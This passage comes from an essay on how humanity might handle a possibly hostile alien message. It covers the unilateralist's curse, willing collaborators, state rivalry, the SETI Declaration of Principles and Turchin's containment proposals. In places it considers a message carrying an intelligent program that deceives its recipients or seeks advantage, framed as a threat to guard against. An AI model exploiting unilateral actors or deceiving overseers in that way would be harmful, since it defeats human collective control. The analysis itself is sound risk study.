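If there were 200 recipients, roughly the number of countries in the world, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept is about 87 per cent. To keep that chance below 10 per cent, each recipient's chance of accepting would have to be no more than about 0.05 per cent.

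Recipients wouldn't decide completely independently, since they would read the same message and listen to many of the same experts. If they always made the same choice, the chance would stay at 1 per cent. The task matters too, because a single enthusiastic laboratory couldn't have built the machine in *Contact*, but one person might be able to run a program.

A recipient could comply without being greedy or foolish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The unilateralist's curse is that when the action is harmful, the person who overestimates its value the most decides for the whole group.

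In one of their examples, the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and about 58 per cent with five.

One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. He reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

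Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone hold back enough to cancel the curse. One way is for each person to consider what it would mean if everyone else had decided against acting, and to require a higher estimated value before going ahead. In another of their examples, in which good and bad actions are equally common, the best threshold rises from 0 for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. They also suggest that people share their evidence and reasoning, but note that sharing can itself be the dangerous act. Sharing a message that contains a program could easily be dangerous in this way.

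### Willing collaborators

Some people might help a sender even if they knew it was hostile. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* (2008), the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees a mob beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later sends a message into space from a secret military base. Eight years later, someone on the planet Trisolaris replies and warns her not to answer, because another message would reveal where Earth is and bring an invasion. She answers anyway, inviting the Trisolarans to come and solve humanity's problems.

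Trisolaris sends a fleet that will take 450 years to arrive. Meanwhile, Ye and Mike Evans, an oil heir, lead a secret organization that works for the invaders. One faction wants the invaders to destroy humanity. Another wants to save the Trisolarans by predicting the movements of their three suns, which keep ruining their civilization. A member of the first faction murders a leader of the second, because being able to predict the suns' movements would remove the reason for the invasion.

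Ye answers despite the accurate warning because she has despaired of humanity, and Evans shares her disappointment. Better ways to detect lies would not have stopped either of them. Many real people have also helped foreign powers against governments they hated, as the Tlaxcalans did against the Aztecs. A sender might therefore find helpers without deceiving anyone, although it would presumably find more if it also offered something attractive.

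### Would governments fight over the message?

Governments might compete to control an offer before anyone knew whether it was honest. Kenneth Wisian, a geophysicist and retired American general, and the anthropologist John Traphagan argued in 2020 that even listening for signals is risky for this reason. Wisian explains in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020) that talking to a distant civilization would take large, specialized facilities, and that there might be only about a dozen in the world. That is fewer than the important sites that the United States and its allies decided to attack in Iraq during the Gulf Wars. A superpower might think it could keep its own access and cut off everyone else's. The struggle could lead to espionage, proxy wars or even a world war over information.

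Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, reply that such a monopoly is highly unlikely. Large telescopes are expensive because they can point almost anywhere and observe many frequencies. Once astronomers knew a signal's position and frequency, others could build a dedicated receiver for tens of thousands to millions of dollars, unless the signal was so weak that only the largest dishes could read it. Satellite dishes could handle much of the reception, and no one could tell what their owners were listening to.

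Wright and colleagues also doubt that a message would give one country a sudden advantage. They suggest that medieval scholars could not have built a nuclear weapon from a textbook, because they lacked the necessary physics and industry. A country that did gain a new weapon would still have to fear other countries' nuclear missiles. If the advantage depended on asking questions, each answer would take more than eight years to arrive, even from the nearest star, and rivals could build their own receivers meanwhile.

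Wright and colleagues accept that governments might fight over an imaginary monopoly. They therefore reject Wisian and Traphagan's proposal to protect radio telescopes with security like that of nuclear power plants, because outsiders could take the guards as a sign that astronomers had found something. Wright and colleagues would rather publish the data and educate officials. They cite ITER, an international fusion project in which the United States and China share results despite their rivalry.

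In VICE's *Scientists Are Gaming Out What Humanity Will Do If Aliens Make Contact*, Wisian says many of these criticisms seem valid, but others misrepresent the original argument. He had argued that the scenario's consequences would be too severe to ignore, not that it was likely. He also expects governments to take charge as soon as there is a discovery, whatever scientists have agreed. His proposals include binding treaties, which he calls a long shot, and observatories run jointly by several countries, with data sharing that no single member could interrupt.

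Wright and colleagues are more convincing about who could receive a signal than about how useful it would be. Their doubts about its usefulness are weaker if the signal contains an intelligent program, which could explain itself and answer questions immediately. They themselves name advanced artificial intelligence as one of the few cases in which alien knowledge might give its recipients a profound and lasting advantage. *Beyond the Beacon* (2026) considers competition among companies as well as states, and a company might be as eager as a state to run such a program.

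Rivalry could also make cautious governments reckless. Suppose two governments each think a program is 90 per cent likely to be a trap that would destroy everyone, and 10 per cent likely to give great power to whoever runs it. Neither would run it if nobody else had a copy. But if one is convinced that the other will run it, holding back no longer protects it from the trap, and if the program isn't a trap, its rival gets all the power. Turchin notes that a country could swear not to run the code and others still wouldn't know whether to believe it. This is the same commitment problem that affects the sender's promises.

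Publishing the message would prevent a race to obtain it, but not a race to use it. Wright and colleagues mention the Antarctic Treaty, which lets its members inspect one another's stations. Similar inspections might reveal a half-built reactor, but a program running in an ordinary data centre would be much harder to spot.

### The Declaration of Principles and its gap

Since 1989, scientists have had rules for handling a discovery. The current version is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. Under it, discoverers should first confirm their finding, ideally with the help of other observatories using different instruments. They should then report it fully and openly to the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. No one should reply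 until international consultations have taken place through the UN and other representative bodies.

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (press release, 2026) says that a reply is a decision for all of humanity. It leaves the procedures for a separate agreement, so how humanity would decide is still unclear.

The rules are also voluntary. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drafting group decided not to ask institutions to sign them, and meant them to represent best practice instead. The group invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft in August 2025 and received 30 responses, most of them favourable. Discussion continued that autumn on how strictly to word the rule on replies.

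The Declaration does not cover following instructions in a message. The scientists in *A for Andromeda* could have obeyed the ban on replies and still built the computer. The Declaration even asks discoverers to publish any information they find in the signal, share all relevant data with scientists around the world and store copies in at least two places. Garrett told Cooper that the draft did not expressly address the risk of a harmful message, but its rules on storing data would partly reduce it. Those rules call for "safe, reliable, and resilient handling", but seem better suited to protecting the data than protecting people from it.

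Turchin wants nearly the opposite policy on openness:

| Question | The 2026 Declaration | Turchin's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns where the signal comes from? | Everyone, once scientists have confirmed it | The discoverers and a small group of trustees |
| Who sees the content? | Everyone | Only a few people, using computers with no internet connection |
| May people run programs or build machines from it? | No rule | No |
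| What if the message is dangerous? | No specific rule | Ban further downloads and jam the signal with a satellite |

Turchin would also prefer to postpone the search until humanity has its own powerful artificial intelligence to check messages, or else to concentrate all searching in one centre. He admits that postponement is unlikely, and that an alien intelligence with millions of years of development might defeat ours too. Panov told him that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules.

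A signal would be hard to keep secret. Astronomers can't confirm one without telling other observatories where to look, and Turchin himself says that a private dish 1 to 3 metres across might be enough to download a strong one. Hippke and Learned think containment might work for a message that arrived once, in one place, but not for one that kept repeating. Wright and colleagues point out that even the secrets of nuclear weapons leaked within a few years. Cooper expects civilian discoverers to share a signal because they would need others to confirm it, but says military scientists might keep it to themselves.

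Publishing the message also has dangers, because more people could accept the offer and nobody could withdraw the message afterward. But more people could also look for hidden flaws, and governments would have less reason to suspect each other of holding a secret copy.

Turchin's ban on following instructions doesn't depend on secrecy, and it seems the most useful of his proposals. The Academy could add it to the Declaration by saying that nobody should follow instructions to build or run something before international consultations, just as nobody should reply before them. A voluntary rule wouldn't stop a determined government or a curious programmer, but it would give scientists a reason to refuse, and it would be fairly easy to apply to large projects that need many people. Programs are harder to control, so discoverers might announce the signal at once but hold back any code while experts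 examined it. Those experts would have to come from rival countries, because even a short delay could look like an attempt at monopoly.

### Who should have the final say?

Michaud lists ten kinds of decision that contact would force on governments, and separates the question of who speaks for the Earth from that of who decides. The United Nations might choose a spokesperson fairly easily and still be unable to agree on whether to accept an offer. Wright told VICE that the discoverers shouldn't be the ones to respond, but that nobody yet knows how to produce a response that represents humanity.

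The voting rule would affect which mistakes people made. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, and give the example of the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto most resolutions. Suppose five governments judge an offer independently, and each has a 16 per cent chance of being wrong. If any one of them can accept for everybody, they have a 58 per cent chance of accepting a harmful offer, and if any one can refuse for everybody, they have the same chance of turning down a good one. If three of the five have to agree, the chance of either mistake is about 3 per cent.

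A higher threshold, such as four out of five, would make sense if accepting a false offer would be much worse than missing an honest one. But any threshold works only if the governments that lose the vote respect the result, and if governments make mistakes independently of one another. A skilful deceiver would mislead many governments in the same way at the same time, and a majority vote would then give people much less protection.
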